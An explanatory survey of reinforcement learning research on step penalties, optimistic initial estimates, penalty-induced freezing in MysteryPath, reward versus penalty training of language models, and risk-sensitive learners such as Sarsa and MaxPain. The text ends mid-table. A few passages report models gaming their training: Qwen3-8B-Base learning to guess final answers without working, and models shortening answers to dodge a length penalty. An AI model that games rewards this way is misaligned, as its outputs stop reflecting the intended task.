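The coin-tosser's average roughly doubles with every extra square, so it grows exponentially. A penalty for each step gives a polynomial bound. In a world of n states, each state has fewer than n distinct actions and lies fewer than n moves from the goal, so the budget is at most on the order of n³, the bound Koenig and Simmons report. Earlier researchers had concluded that an agent starting with no knowledge needs either at least exponential time on such problems or a more elaborate learning method. The 1996 proof contradicts them by showing that a very small change to the rewards is enough to avoid exponential time.

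No method that starts with equally little knowledge can guarantee a bound of lower order across all worlds. Koenig and Simmons construct a world in which any such method can need at least (n³ − n)/6 moves, or 1,330 for 20 states. Remembering the layout still helps in many cases. An agent that maps the world as it moves and takes the shortest known route to the next untried action finishes the six-square run in 19 moves instead of 21. The advantage is much larger in another family of worlds. With 101 states, Q-learning can need at least 62,475 moves, while the agent with the map never needs more than 3,974.

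Random exploration also works unusually badly in the corridor. If a wrong move set the agent back one square instead of returning it to the start, an agent moving at random would cross 20 squares in 361 moves on average, and a step penalty would guarantee arrival only within 397 moves. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023) argues that many commonly used environments are similarly forgiving. An agent can solve them by estimating how well each action turns out if it acts at random afterwards, and looking at most a few steps further ahead. The difficulty grows exponentially only with this "effective horizon", which is typically much shorter than the task. A step penalty should therefore matter most where a single mistake undoes a lot of progress.

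### Optimistic starting values

The step cost helps because it makes an initial estimate of zero optimistic. The true value of the first move in the six-square corridor is −5, so an estimate of 0 is too high, and trying the move lowers it. Untried actions keep their inflated estimates, so the agent favours them.

A designer can produce the same effect without penalties by raising the starting estimates, which is the alternative remedy Koenig and Simmons give. Suppose reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, every other move earns 0, γ is 0.9 and all estimates start at 1. The first time the agent tries an action that doesn't reach the goal, that action's estimate drops to 0.9 while the estimates for untried actions stay at 1, so the agent searches as systematically as it does with penalties.

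Conversely, a penalty does not encourage exploration if the starting estimates are too low. With γ = 0.9, a penalty of 1 on every step forever adds up to −10. If every estimate starts at −20, trying an action raises its estimate to −1 + 0.9 × (−20) = −19. The agent then prefers that action to the untried ones and repeats it.

### The same effect in neural networks

Most modern agents have far too many states to store values in a table, so a neural network estimates them instead. Before training, its outputs are usually close to zero. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) shows that adding a constant b to every reward in this setting has the same effect as keeping the original rewards and starting the estimates at −b/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, subtracting 1 from every reward is equivalent to starting every estimate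 10 higher. The agent therefore explores more when the constant is negative and sticks to what it knows when the constant is positive.

The first example is a maze with a reward of 1 in the far corner and none elsewhere. Subtracting a constant from the reward greatly sped up Q-learning and worked better than adding a count-based bonus, an extra reward for visiting states the agent has rarely seen.

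Three sets of experiments test the theory, each with ten training runs per method. The first is on offline learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything itself. Curiosity is harmful there because the agent can't correct an inflated estimate for an action missing from the recordings. As the theory predicts, a positive constant improved two existing offline algorithms and a negative one made them worse. At least one set of recordings came from Hopper, a one-legged robot. A positive constant also rewards Hopper for staying upright, so some of the improvement there may not come from caution about unfamiliar actions.

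In the second set, agents learned to control simulated walking robots. Each agent trained three value networks on the same experience, one with 0.5 added to the rewards, one with 0.5 subtracted and one with the rewards unchanged. It picked one network at random for each policy update. This method outperformed the standard algorithm in all five environments. In most of them it also outperformed two other methods that use several networks, so the different constants seem to add a benefit beyond that of the extra networks.

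The third set is the most directly relevant to penalties. Sun and colleagues used four grid worlds and the classic problem of driving an underpowered car up a hill. In all five tasks, the agent rarely finds a reward by accident. They compared a standard deep Q-learner with one that received a penalty of 0.5 at every step, and the penalty improved exploration. They also tested Random Network Distillation, a popular exploration bonus. It trains one network to predict the outputs of another, fixed network, and rewards the agent where the predictions are still poor, which is mostly in unfamiliar places.

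The bonus on its own made the Q-learner worse in every task. It starts at about 1 everywhere, so at first it acts like a positive constant and makes the agent cautious. The agent also receives the bonus for a new place only after visiting it, and if it always takes the action with the highest estimate, it may never go there. Subtracting 1 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, made the agent perform better than the plain Q-learner. Subtracting 1.5 worked better still, so the most effective exploration bonus in these tests was a penalty that was smaller in unfamiliar places.

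Adding a constant to the reward is exactly equivalent to changing the starting estimate only if the agent receives the constant forever. These tasks end when the agent reaches the goal, so a step penalty also favours short episodes, as in the grid world with two exits. Sun and colleagues have no theory of how large the constant should be.

### An invisible path

The contrary result comes from a game called MysteryPath. The agent sees its position on a grid and the goal, but not the path between them. If it steps off the path, it falls and returns to the start. The path stays the same throughout an episode, which lasts at most 128 steps, and changes for the next one. A good player probes for the path, remembers which squares were safe, retraces them after each fall and probes further.

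Malegaonkar and colleagues trained six kinds of neural network on this game, five with some form of memory and one without. They trained each combination of network and reward scheme ten times, for 20 million steps each time. The baseline scheme gave a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing else. A second scheme added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. A third gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the path and had no penalties. They also tested two exploration bonuses. E3B gives a reward at every step according to how much the current view differs from earlier views in the same episode. NovelD gives a reward when the agent moves somewhere less familiar than the place it left, but only on the first visit in an episode.

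The figures are success rates near the end of training.

| Network | Goal reward only | With penalty | Penalty and E3B | Penalty and NovelD | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| LSTM | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| RetNet | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
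| No memory | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

With the penalty and no bonus, every network failed. The agents stopped falling, but they used up all 128 steps without reaching the goal. Their policies still had high entropy, so their behaviour was varied by that measure, but they moved only among the few squares they already knew to be safe.

Malegaonkar and colleagues describe the falls as avoidable, so the penalty leaves the best possible score unchanged. This is true for an agent that already knows the path, but a real agent has to find a new path in every episode and will sometimes fall while searching. Even with a bonus, a trained GatedDeltaNet agent fell about seven times per episode. At 1/128 per fall, the penalties total about 0.05, which is small compared with a success rate around 0.6, so exploring is clearly worthwhile for this agent.

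Exploring is not worthwhile for a beginner, because a penalty that looks negligible beside the final reward can be large compared with that reward multiplied by the beginner's chance of earning it. The GRU agent with the E3B bonus fell about 14 times per episode, for a total penalty of 0.11. An agent that falls this often must reach the goal in more than 11 per cent of its episodes to gain from exploring, whereas it incurs no penalty by standing on safe squares. The predator that leaves the field before it has learned to hunt is in the same position.

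Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the failure to the agents never receiving the final reward, and report that no penalised run without a bonus reached the goal. With a bonus, the first success came within about 10,000 steps in all twelve runs that they list. This comparison is harder to interpret because the algorithm collects 8,192 steps before it first updates the policy, and eleven of the twelve first successes came earlier than that. Those agents had learned nothing yet, so they must have found the goal by luck, and it is odd that equally untrained agents without a bonus never did. The collapse is not in doubt, but the agents may have learned from the penalty to stay put before they could learn anything else from a few lucky successes.

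### What the exploration bonuses repaired

Both bonuses helped the penalised agents recover, with RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reaching between 0.55 and 0.59. These two networks do about as well with the same bonuses and no penalty (0.53 to 0.63), so the penalty did not improve their success even when a bonus offset its harm.

Averaged over training, the E3B bonus was 2.6 times the per-step penalty and the NovelD bonus was 0.3 times. Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that a bonus works by breaking the stagnation and does not have to exceed the penalty. The averages don't quite establish this, because NovelD gives a bonus only on some steps, the ones on which an agent enters new squares. If those were one step in ten, the bonus on them would be about three times the penalty.

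More exploration also isn't enough by itself. Without a penalty, E3B raised the success rate by 0.46 for GatedDeltaNet but only 0.03 for the LSTM, and lowered it from 0.06 to almost nothing for the network without memory. An agent gains little from exploring a place where it falls if it can't remember where that was. A larger bonus isn't necessarily better either. Success disappeared when the researchers made the E3B bonus about three times as large, although they tried this only once for each of two networks.

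The reward for progress did better than the penalty in every network, and RetNet and GatedDeltaNet reached success rates of 0.75 and 0.67 without any exploration bonus. Adding E3B to the progress reward lowered the success of four of the five networks with memory, presumably by distracting them from a reward that already guided them along the path. NovelD interfered less and raised GatedDeltaNet to 0.82, the highest rate for any combination in this game. These results favour a positive-only design, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to penalties, because a designer has to know the hidden path to reward progress along it, and each reward gives the agent some of that knowledge.

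### A free place to stand

One small change to the six-square corridor can reproduce the freeze. Suppose the agent may also rest in square 1 for a reward of zero, while every move still gives a reward of −1. The estimate for resting starts at zero and stays there, because resting leads back to the same square. The estimate for stepping forward falls to −1 after the first try. When the agent next returns to square 1, resting has the higher estimate, so the agent rests and never leaves again.

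Without the resting place, the agent's estimate of every familiar action keeps falling until it has to try something new. The resting place lets the agent get exactly zero by doing nothing, so its estimate of that action never falls, and zero is no longer an optimistic estimate for actions it hasn't tried.

Penalising mistakes does not always make an agent freeze. Suppose the corridor has no resting place and the agent loses 1 point only when it falls back to the start. Each fall lowers the agent's estimate for the action that caused it, while the estimates for forward steps stay at zero, so the agent never repeats a mistake. It reaches the goal in 19 moves, two fewer than when every move was penalised. The penalty helps because the corridor never changes, so the agent can remember which actions were bad. In MysteryPath the path is new in every episode, and a square that was wrong last time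 may be right now, so the agent can carry over only the general lesson that stepping onto unknown squares tends to bring a penalty.

A positive reward can also discourage exploration. A fourth version of MysteryPath replaced the penalty with a tiny reward (0.1/128) each time an agent returned to a square it had already visited. Even an agent that collected this reward forever would gain only about 0.16 after discounting, far less than the 1 for reaching the goal. The five networks with memory still dropped to success rates between 0.02 and 0.07, and E3B brought RetNet and GatedDeltaNet back to 0.55 and 0.62. Rewarding agents for staying with what they know lowers success nearly as much as penalising them for leaving it, so the sign of the reward does not cause the freeze.

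In a second task, a penalty of comparable size caused no collapse. The agent sees an object near its starting point, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at a junction. Each move carried a penalty of 1/845, and an episode lasted at most 845 steps. Without a bonus, the GRU, LSTM and RetNet agents scored about 0.50, the level expected from guessing, with or without the penalty. With the penalty, GatedDeltaNet scored 0.68 instead of 0.76 and Mamba-2 scored 0.79 instead of 0.86, which are small differences given how much the runs varied.

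Malegaonkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the lack of a penalty-free place to stay in the second task. However, their appendix describes a penalty-free action in that task, which they call a sanctuary, so this can't be the whole explanation. A better explanation is the chance of success. An agent that walks to the junction and guesses will be right half the time, so its expected return is 0.5 minus the penalties for its moves, which is positive if the walk takes fewer than about 420 moves. A beginner therefore has good reason to set out before it has learned anything about the objects, whereas in MysteryPath a beginner that sets out usually falls.

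### How far the results carry over

The two lines of research also use different kinds of learner. Koenig and Simmons, and Sun and colleagues, study value-based methods, which estimate what each action is worth and favour the action with the highest estimate. Malegaonkar and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method. PPO adjusts the probability of each action directly, raising it when the action turns out better than expected and lowering it when the action turns out worse.

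PPO learns from experience how much reward to expect. If every step carries a penalty of 1, its estimates soon include that penalty, and familiar actions no longer turn out worse than expected. The penalty may briefly push the agent towards untried actions before the estimates adjust, but not with the steady pressure seen in the corridor. The junction task fits this account, since penalising every move did not improve the three networks that were stuck at guessing. This is weak evidence, though, because those agents could avoid the penalty by choosing the unpenalised action.

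The difference may also explain why an ordinary positive bonus harmed Sun and colleagues' Q-learner but rescued the PPO agents. A bonus that is the same everywhere makes a Q-learner undervalue whatever it hasn't tried, whereas PPO learns to predict the bonus and responds only to differences between places. PPO also picks its actions at random according to its probabilities, so it reaches new places by chance often enough to collect the bonus there.

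A designer who trains with PPO therefore can't rely on a penalty on each step to produce the systematic search that Koenig and Simmons proved for Q-learning. It is less certain whether the freeze extends to value-based learners. The resting place stops a Q-learner that starts from zero, but Malegaonkar and colleagues tested only PPO, in worlds with a few discrete actions.

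## Does penalising wrong answers keep language models more varied than rewarding right ones?

In MysteryPath, a small penalty for wrong steps taught agents to stand still on safe squares. A language model answering a maths problem has no such safe option, because a checker marks every answer right or wrong. Several teams have found that penalties preserve variety in this setting, while rewards reduce it.

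### Training on checkable answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and picks one at random according to those probabilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model answers each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. A correct answer gets a reward of +1 and a wrong one gets −1, and every token in an answer receives that answer's reward.

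Most RLVR systems adjust these numbers before using them. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward for all answers to a problem from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. These values are the same whether wrong answers originally score 0 or −1, so a system that uses only ones and zeros still penalises wrong answers.

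Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, separated rewards from penalties. Positive-only training updates the model on correct answers alone, each worth +1, and negative-only training on wrong answers alone, each worth −1. They had to switch off the adjustment because it would have turned a set of identical rewards into zeros.

They measured the results with Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each problem 40 per cent of the time. The first model has the higher Pass@1, at 50 per cent compared with 40. With eight attempts per problem, the first model still scores 50 per cent, but the second scores 98. A high Pass@k at large k therefore requires a model to keep some chance of success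 on many problems.

### One update on three tokens

Behind each probability is a raw score called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. After the model picks a token and the answer earns a reward r, training changes the logits as follows, where p is each token's own probability:

picked token: r(1 − p)

every other token: −r p

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) derive this rule in *Entropy Polarity in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. The full rule also multiplies every change by a step size. Zhu and colleagues' formula has the picked token's probability as an extra factor, but their training objective divides by the same probability, so the factor cancels.

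In a simple example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the step size is 1, which is far larger than in real training. Rewarding the first token raises its logit by 0.4 and lowers the other two by 0.3 and 0.1. Penalising it reverses these changes.

| Update | First token | Second token | Third token | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
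| Reward the first | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| Penalise the first | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 1.41 |
| Penalise the second | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| Penalise the third | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| Reward the third | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 1.56 |

Penalising the model's most likely token increases variety, while penalising either of the other two reduces it. The largest gain in the table comes from rewarding the least likely token.

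*On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for when a small training step raises entropy. Each token has a score of p(H + ln p), where p is its probability and H is the entropy measured with natural logarithms. Penalising a token raises entropy if its score is above the probability-weighted average, and rewarding it does the opposite. The three scores here are 0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, and the average is 0.10, so entropy rises only if the first token is penalised. The paper also shows that the differences from the average cancel out if the model picks tokens according to its own probabilities. Penalties given regardless of correctness would therefore leave entropy unchanged on average. They raise it only if the model's mistakes tend to be tokens it was confident about.

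Even penalising the most likely token can reduce variety if training does it repeatedly. A second penalty on the first token changes the probabilities to 0.23, 0.64 and 0.13 and the entropy to 1.28 bits, slightly below its starting value. A third changes the probabilities to 0.07, 0.83 and 0.10 and lowers the entropy to 0.83 bits. Most of the lost probability goes to the second token, because the update raises each remaining logit in proportion to that token's probability. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this the squeezing effect and argues that negative feedback speeds up the collapse into low entropy. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) proves that, in a single update, a stronger penalty never spreads the probability more evenly among the tokens the model did not pick. In the example, the second token starts three times as likely as the third and is 3.7 times as likely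 after one penalty.

If the runner-up is also wrong, it is penalised too, and its probability shifts to other answers. If it is right, negative-only training stops there and leaves the model confident in a correct answer. The squeezing effect is therefore a problem mainly when there are several good answers and the most likely one takes probability from the others.

### Positive-only against negative-only training

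Zhu and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B, on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, with eight answers per problem in each round. They tested the models on other MATH problems and on two competition sets, AIME 2025 and AMC23. GRPO and PPO learn from both right and wrong answers. The weighted method does too, but it cuts the reward for correct answers to 0.1. These are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores in per cent.

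| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME, k = 1 | AIME, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Positive-only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Negative-only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
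| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

Negative-only training raised Pass@1 almost as much as the standard methods without ever reinforcing a correct answer, and it did not lower Pass@256. Positive-only training had the highest Pass@1 on both competition sets but fell behind the untrained model as k grew, starting at k = 4 on MATH. Entropy on the test problems followed the same pattern, staying close to the untrained model's level under negative-only training, falling quickly under positive-only training and declining more gradually under GRPO and PPO.

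The MATH results are the strongest evidence. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7 and 53.3 per cent is two problems. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) claims in its title that every gain in Pass@1 comes with a loss in Pass@k. The MATH averages show no such loss for negative-only training, although losses on individual problems may not show up in an average.

The researchers tested whether training could bring out an ability Qwen3-4B already had. In its "thinking" mode, the model reasons at length and gets 94.5 per cent of MATH problems right at the first attempt. They trained it with that mode switched off. Negative-only training raised its score to 94.0 per cent, and GRPO raised it to 93.9. Positive-only training brought no improvement and made Pass@k on MATH and AMC23 significantly worse, apparently because it reinforced behaviour that was already dominant.

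### Why the two halves differ at all

Positive-only training scores right answers 1 and wrong answers 0, while negative-only training scores them 0 and −1. The difference in results is puzzling because the two scoring schemes differ only by a constant. Every answer receives exactly one reward, so the constant shouldn't change which behaviour is optimal.

It doesn't affect the average update either. Suppose the first of the three tokens is right and the others are wrong. The model picks the first token 60 per cent of the time, so positive-only training changes the logits on average by

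0.6 × (0.4, −0.3, −0.1) = (0.24, −0.18, −0.06)

Negative-only training acts on the second token 30 per cent of the time and on the third 10 per cent:

0.3 × (0.6, −0.7, 0.1) + 0.1 × (0.6, 0.3, −0.9) = (0.24, −0.18, −0.06)

The measured differences must therefore come from the practical details of training. Real training samples eight answers per problem instead of using all possible ones, makes several updates from the same batch and limits the size of each update. Problems the model has already mastered are a likely source of the differences. If all eight answers are correct, positive-only training still reinforces the sampled solutions, and over many rounds one of them can become dominant by chance. Negative-only training makes no update on such a problem, which Zhu and colleagues count among its main advantages.

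By the same reasoning, negative-only training should cause trouble on problems the model can't solve. If all eight answers are wrong, positive-only training does nothing, while negative-only training pushes the model away from everything in those answers, including their grammar. Zhu and colleagues did see performance decline noticeably when negative-only training ran for hundreds of updates. The weighted method did not have this problem, so even a small reward for correct answers seems to prevent the decline.

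### Other models and longer training

Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models for 300 steps, with a different set of maths problems. They confirmed that negative samples maintained entropy while positive samples reduced it. Answers also grew longer under negative-only training and shorter under positive-only training.

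The gain in reasoning range did not carry over as well. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model Zhu and colleagues had used, positive-only and negative-only training each improved results, but negative-only training only matched the standard method's Pass@32. On DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned from another model's worked solutions, each made reasoning worse. On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training taught the model to guess the final answer without any working, and negative-only training eventually made it produce garbled text. Tang and colleagues conclude that the wider reasoning range is "limited to certain models" and that training needs both kinds of sample.

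After negative-only training, answers also contained the largest number of short word sequences that had never appeared before. This is weaker evidence of new reasoning than it seems, because garbled text also contains many new sequences.

They then varied the weights of rewards and penalties on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The ratio mattered more than the absolute sizes, and results on held-out problems were best when rewards were weighted half as heavily as penalties. Zhu and colleagues favoured penalties much more strongly, with a ratio of one to ten, but both teams did better by weighting penalties more heavily than rewards.

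*EAPO* (2026) extends the comparison to open-ended questions, which have no final number for a program to check. With Qwen3-8B, positive-only training again made entropy drop rapidly, while negative-only training kept it higher and produced longer responses. Reward rose faster under negative-only training, whereas Tang and colleagues found that emphasising negative samples made reward rise more slowly. The effect on entropy is therefore better established than the effect on learning speed. Almost all of this evidence comes from Qwen models or models built on them, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that their method suits models with strong prior knowledge.

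Garbled text also appears in training that wasn't deliberately designed to use only penalties. *Negative Advantages Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studied agents trained with GRPO to search for information over several turns. Penalties outweighed rewards for almost all of training, and the agents' language broke down. Training kept penalising well-formed answers that reached a wrong conclusion, and there were too few rewards to keep the model's language coherent. The evidence is a correlation, but it fits what happened to Qwen3-8B-Base.

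A penalty for length on wrong answers can cause another kind of collapse. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, a 2026 study of efficiency training, rewarded correct answers for being brief and penalised wrong answers according to their length, at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10. Any such penalty, however small, made training unstable. The study defines collapse as reasoning shrinking below a threshold (500 tokens, for example) and accuracy falling by at least 5 per cent for 200 steps. Like the predator that leaves a hunt early, a model that expects to be wrong can reduce its penalty by giving a shorter answer. Removing the penalty eliminated this failure, but one run with a different starting point still collapsed midway.

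These results count against the strongest claim made for penalties, which is that telling a model what to avoid is enough. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) makes this claim, citing Zhu and colleagues' result, on the grounds that errors are easier to list than good answers. But a maths problem has one right answer and endless wrong ones, so its errors are harder to list. Negative-only training works when the model already ranks the right answer close behind its mistakes, so that the probability taken from the mistakes goes to the right answer.

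### Variety from rewards

In the example, rewarding an unlikely token adds more variety than any penalty, so a designer should be able to get variety from rewards. Tang and colleagues tested this by changing the weights of individual tokens. Stronger penalties raised entropy when applied to likely tokens and lowered it when applied to unlikely ones. Stronger rewards had the opposite effects, as in the three-token table.

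They then built a method that doubles the reward for the least likely fifth of tokens in correct answers and doubles the penalty for the most likely fifth in wrong ones, with both effects fading as training goes on. Qwen3-8B-Base trained with this method averaged 53.2 per cent across three maths tests, against 48.3 without either change. Removing only the extra rewards or only the extra penalties lowered the average to 50.8.

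Another approach rewards correct answers more when they are rare. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives the update that directly maximises Pass@k. In its simplest form, the update multiplies the reward for a correct answer by the chance that k − 1 answers drawn at random from the other samples are all wrong. With eight answers and k = 4, a lone correct answer keeps its full reward. If four are correct, each keeps 11 per cent, and if six are correct they get no reward, because any four answers must include a correct one. The update therefore stops reinforcing problems the model has mastered, without penalising any answer.

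GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that varied behaviour is the rational response to not knowing exactly what the reward should be. Their method replaces the single reward function with several, each with a probability. The model produces a set of answers, each reward function scores the set by its best answer, and training maximises the average of those scores.

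Suppose answers A and B are both acceptable, and there are two equally likely reward functions, one that gives 1 only for A and one that gives 1 only for B. A model that always answers A averages 0.5, because it satisfies only the first function. A model that gives two answers, choosing evenly between A and B each time, averages 0.75, because it satisfies each function unless both answers miss, which happens a quarter of the time. Ordinary training doesn't favour either policy, since a single answer earns 0.5 on average under both. The designer can also set the mixture by changing the probabilities of the reward functions. With two samples and probabilities of 0.7 for the first function and 0.3 for the second, the best policy answers A 70 per cent of the time.

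This method requires no penalty. An answer's credit is the amount by which it raises the best score in the set, which can be zero but never negative. However, the designer has to supply the reward functions, and so has to know in advance which kinds of variety are wanted.

An entropy bonus, the more common remedy, doesn't require such knowledge, but it rewards the model for spreading its probability indiscriminately. The best policy under it therefore gives every action some chance, including very bad ones. Zhu and colleagues similarly object that an entropy bonus lowers the probability of correct tokens the model is confident in, and can promote implausible tokens merely because they are unlikely.

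### Are varied answers better answers?

*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) points out that a model can raise its entropy by spreading probability over invalid outputs, so entropy alone can't show which training method keeps models more varied. Pass@k is a better measure because it counts only problems the model gets right, but it doesn't measure variety among good answers. A model that always repeated a single correct solution for each problem would score 100 per cent at every k.

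Scores at very large values of k also partly reflect luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Scores at k = 8 are less affected, because eight guesses would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. Zhu and colleagues' negative-only model scored 24.1 per cent on AIME at k = 8, against 18.6 for the positive-only model and 17.9 for the untrained one, so at least part of its advantage comes from solving problems rather than guessing.

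That variety is useful to someone with a program that can check 256 attempts, but someone who reads a single answer is better served by a high Pass@1, and the least varied model had the highest Pass@1 on both competition sets. The difficulty of the problem matters too. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training should sharpen the model's answers to easy problems and preserve entropy on problems at the edge of its ability, where committing early can mean committing to a wrong answer. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) makes a similar distinction between positions within a single answer. Penalties applied where the model was uncertain improved both Pass@32 and average accuracy, so variety and correctness need not conflict.

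GX-Chen and colleagues provide the clearest case of variety among correct answers. They trained a model on MATH with four reward functions, each of which rewarded only correct answers of a certain length. Ordinary training produced mostly answers of 400 to 1,600 characters, while their method produced answers of all four lengths with the same overall accuracy, so a reader could get either a short solution or a detailed one.

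Variety improved correctness when the reward was unreliable. In another experiment, eight judges scored each answer, but only six, three or one of them had the right solution, and the model was not told which. Training on the judges' average score encourages a model to settle on whatever most of them approve, right or wrong. GX-Chen and colleagues' method worked better with these noisy scores than ordinary training or two more pessimistic ways of combining them. Its models also had a higher Pass@k on AIME 2025, which they had not seen in training.

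## Do agents learn to avoid what they are penalised for?

A penalty lowers an agent's estimate of an action's value, but the agent may still travel close to the danger. How far away it stays depends partly on its learning rule. In a cliff-walking example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, two agents with different learning rules face the same penalties but settle on different routes.

### The cliff walk

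The agent starts in the bottom left-hand corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns and has to reach the bottom right-hand corner. The ten squares in between are a cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping onto the cliff gives −100 and puts the agent back at the start. There is no discounting. The shortest route runs along the edge of the cliff and takes 13 moves.

While it learns, the agent takes the action with the highest estimate nine times out of ten and otherwise picks one of the four directions at random. On an edge square, it therefore has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off.

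Q-learning values each new square by the best move available there. The other rule, Sarsa (short for "state, action, reward, state, action"), values it by the move the agent actually makes:

Q-learning: new estimate = reward + highest estimate in the next state

Sarsa: new estimate = reward + estimate of the action the agent takes next

In practice, both rules move the old estimate only part of the way towards the new one, so Sarsa's estimates average over many next actions, including the random ones. Suppose the agent has just arrived on an edge square five moves from the goal. The last column gives the return if the agent makes no mistakes after its next move.

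| Next move | Chance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.5% | −5 |
| Up | 2.5% | −7 |
| Left | 2.5% | −7 |
| Down, off the cliff | 2.5% | −113 |

Q-learning values the edge square at −5. Sarsa's average is −7.8, about 2.8 points lower, because it includes the risk of a random move. Over ten edge squares that risk adds up to about 28 points, whereas walking one row further up takes only two extra moves. Sarsa therefore learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid, while Q-learning learns the route along the edge.

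An agent that never moved at random would never fall from the edge, so the route Q-learning finds there is the best one. During training, however, the agent sometimes does move at random, and it falls on more than one trip in five and earns less reward than an agent using Sarsa. A larger penalty, such as −1,000, would not help, because Q-learning would still value each edge square by its best next move and take the same route.

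Sarsa is cautious because the agent sometimes moves at random. If the designer gradually reduces these random moves, both agents end up on the path along the edge. *On-Policy Learning*, a textbook section on Sarsa, gives the example of a robot near the top of a flight of stairs, where the best policy may be dangerous while the robot is still exploring. In Gao's grid world, the robot can slip sideways whichever move it chooses. Q-learning would learn to allow for these slips, though not for the agent's own random moves, because the slips affect where each chosen move leads.

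### Predicting punishment separately

In *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (2017), Elfwing and Seymour argue that best-case predictions, like those in Q-learning, do not always lead to the safest behaviour. Their algorithm, MaxPain, also learns worst-case predictions. Seymour describes the two kinds of prediction as "what to do" and "what not to do", and argues that learning them separately preserves information that a single estimate can lose. For instance, a single estimate of zero could describe an empty square or a square with a berry and a wasps' nest.

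MaxPain estimates positive rewards and penalties separately. It assumes the best next action when estimating rewards, as in Q-learning, and the worst next action when estimating penalties. The agent then scales the two estimates and combines them to choose an action.

If the agent assumes it will take the worst next action, a penalty also lowers its estimates for earlier steps. Suppose a corridor leads through squares A, B and C to a pit, falling in gives −1, and γ is 0.9. Under either rule, the estimate for stepping from C into the pit is −1. If the agent assumes the best next action, the estimate for stepping from B to C is 0, because it can always turn back at C, so only the final step has a negative estimate. If it assumes the worst, the estimate is −0.9 for stepping from B to C and −0.81 for stepping from A to B. Turning back at C is also worth −0.81, which is better than −1, so the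 action with the highest estimate there leads away from the pit.

Wang and Uchibe (2024), in *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, tested how agents learn from penalties in a grid world and a chain of states. Penalties spread poorly across the states when the update used the best next action or the average of all next actions, but they did spread when it gave more weight to the worst. An agent that followed the punishment estimates directly would seek punishment, so the algorithm reverses those preferences before using them.

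When an agent estimates penalties separately from rewards, the weight it gives to the penalty estimate matters as much as the separation itself. A worst-case estimate reflects how near a danger is, not how likely the agent is to run into it, so an agent that weights it heavily may avoid a safe path along a cliff. If the agent gives the estimate little weight, it hardly responds to penalties at all, because its reward estimates leave them out.

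Elfwing and Seymour tested MaxPain in a grid world and in a delayed version of the problem with the underpowered car. They report substantially better early exploration and learning, and much safer behaviour. But *A Story of Two Streams* (2019), which used MaxPain as a baseline for another algorithm that separates rewards from punishments, found that it performed poorly in a game. Researchers may take less care with a baseline than with their own method, but the result suggests that MaxPain's advantage does not extend to every task.

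In a later version, *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, Wang and Uchibe (2026) trained a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, to drive through three mazes using camera images and a laser scanner. Reaching the goal gave +5 and each collision gave −0.5. They compared four learning methods over five runs each, with the same rewards and the same system for processing images and scans.

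| Method | How it handles the penalty | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | one estimate, assumes the best next action | longest routes and most collisions |
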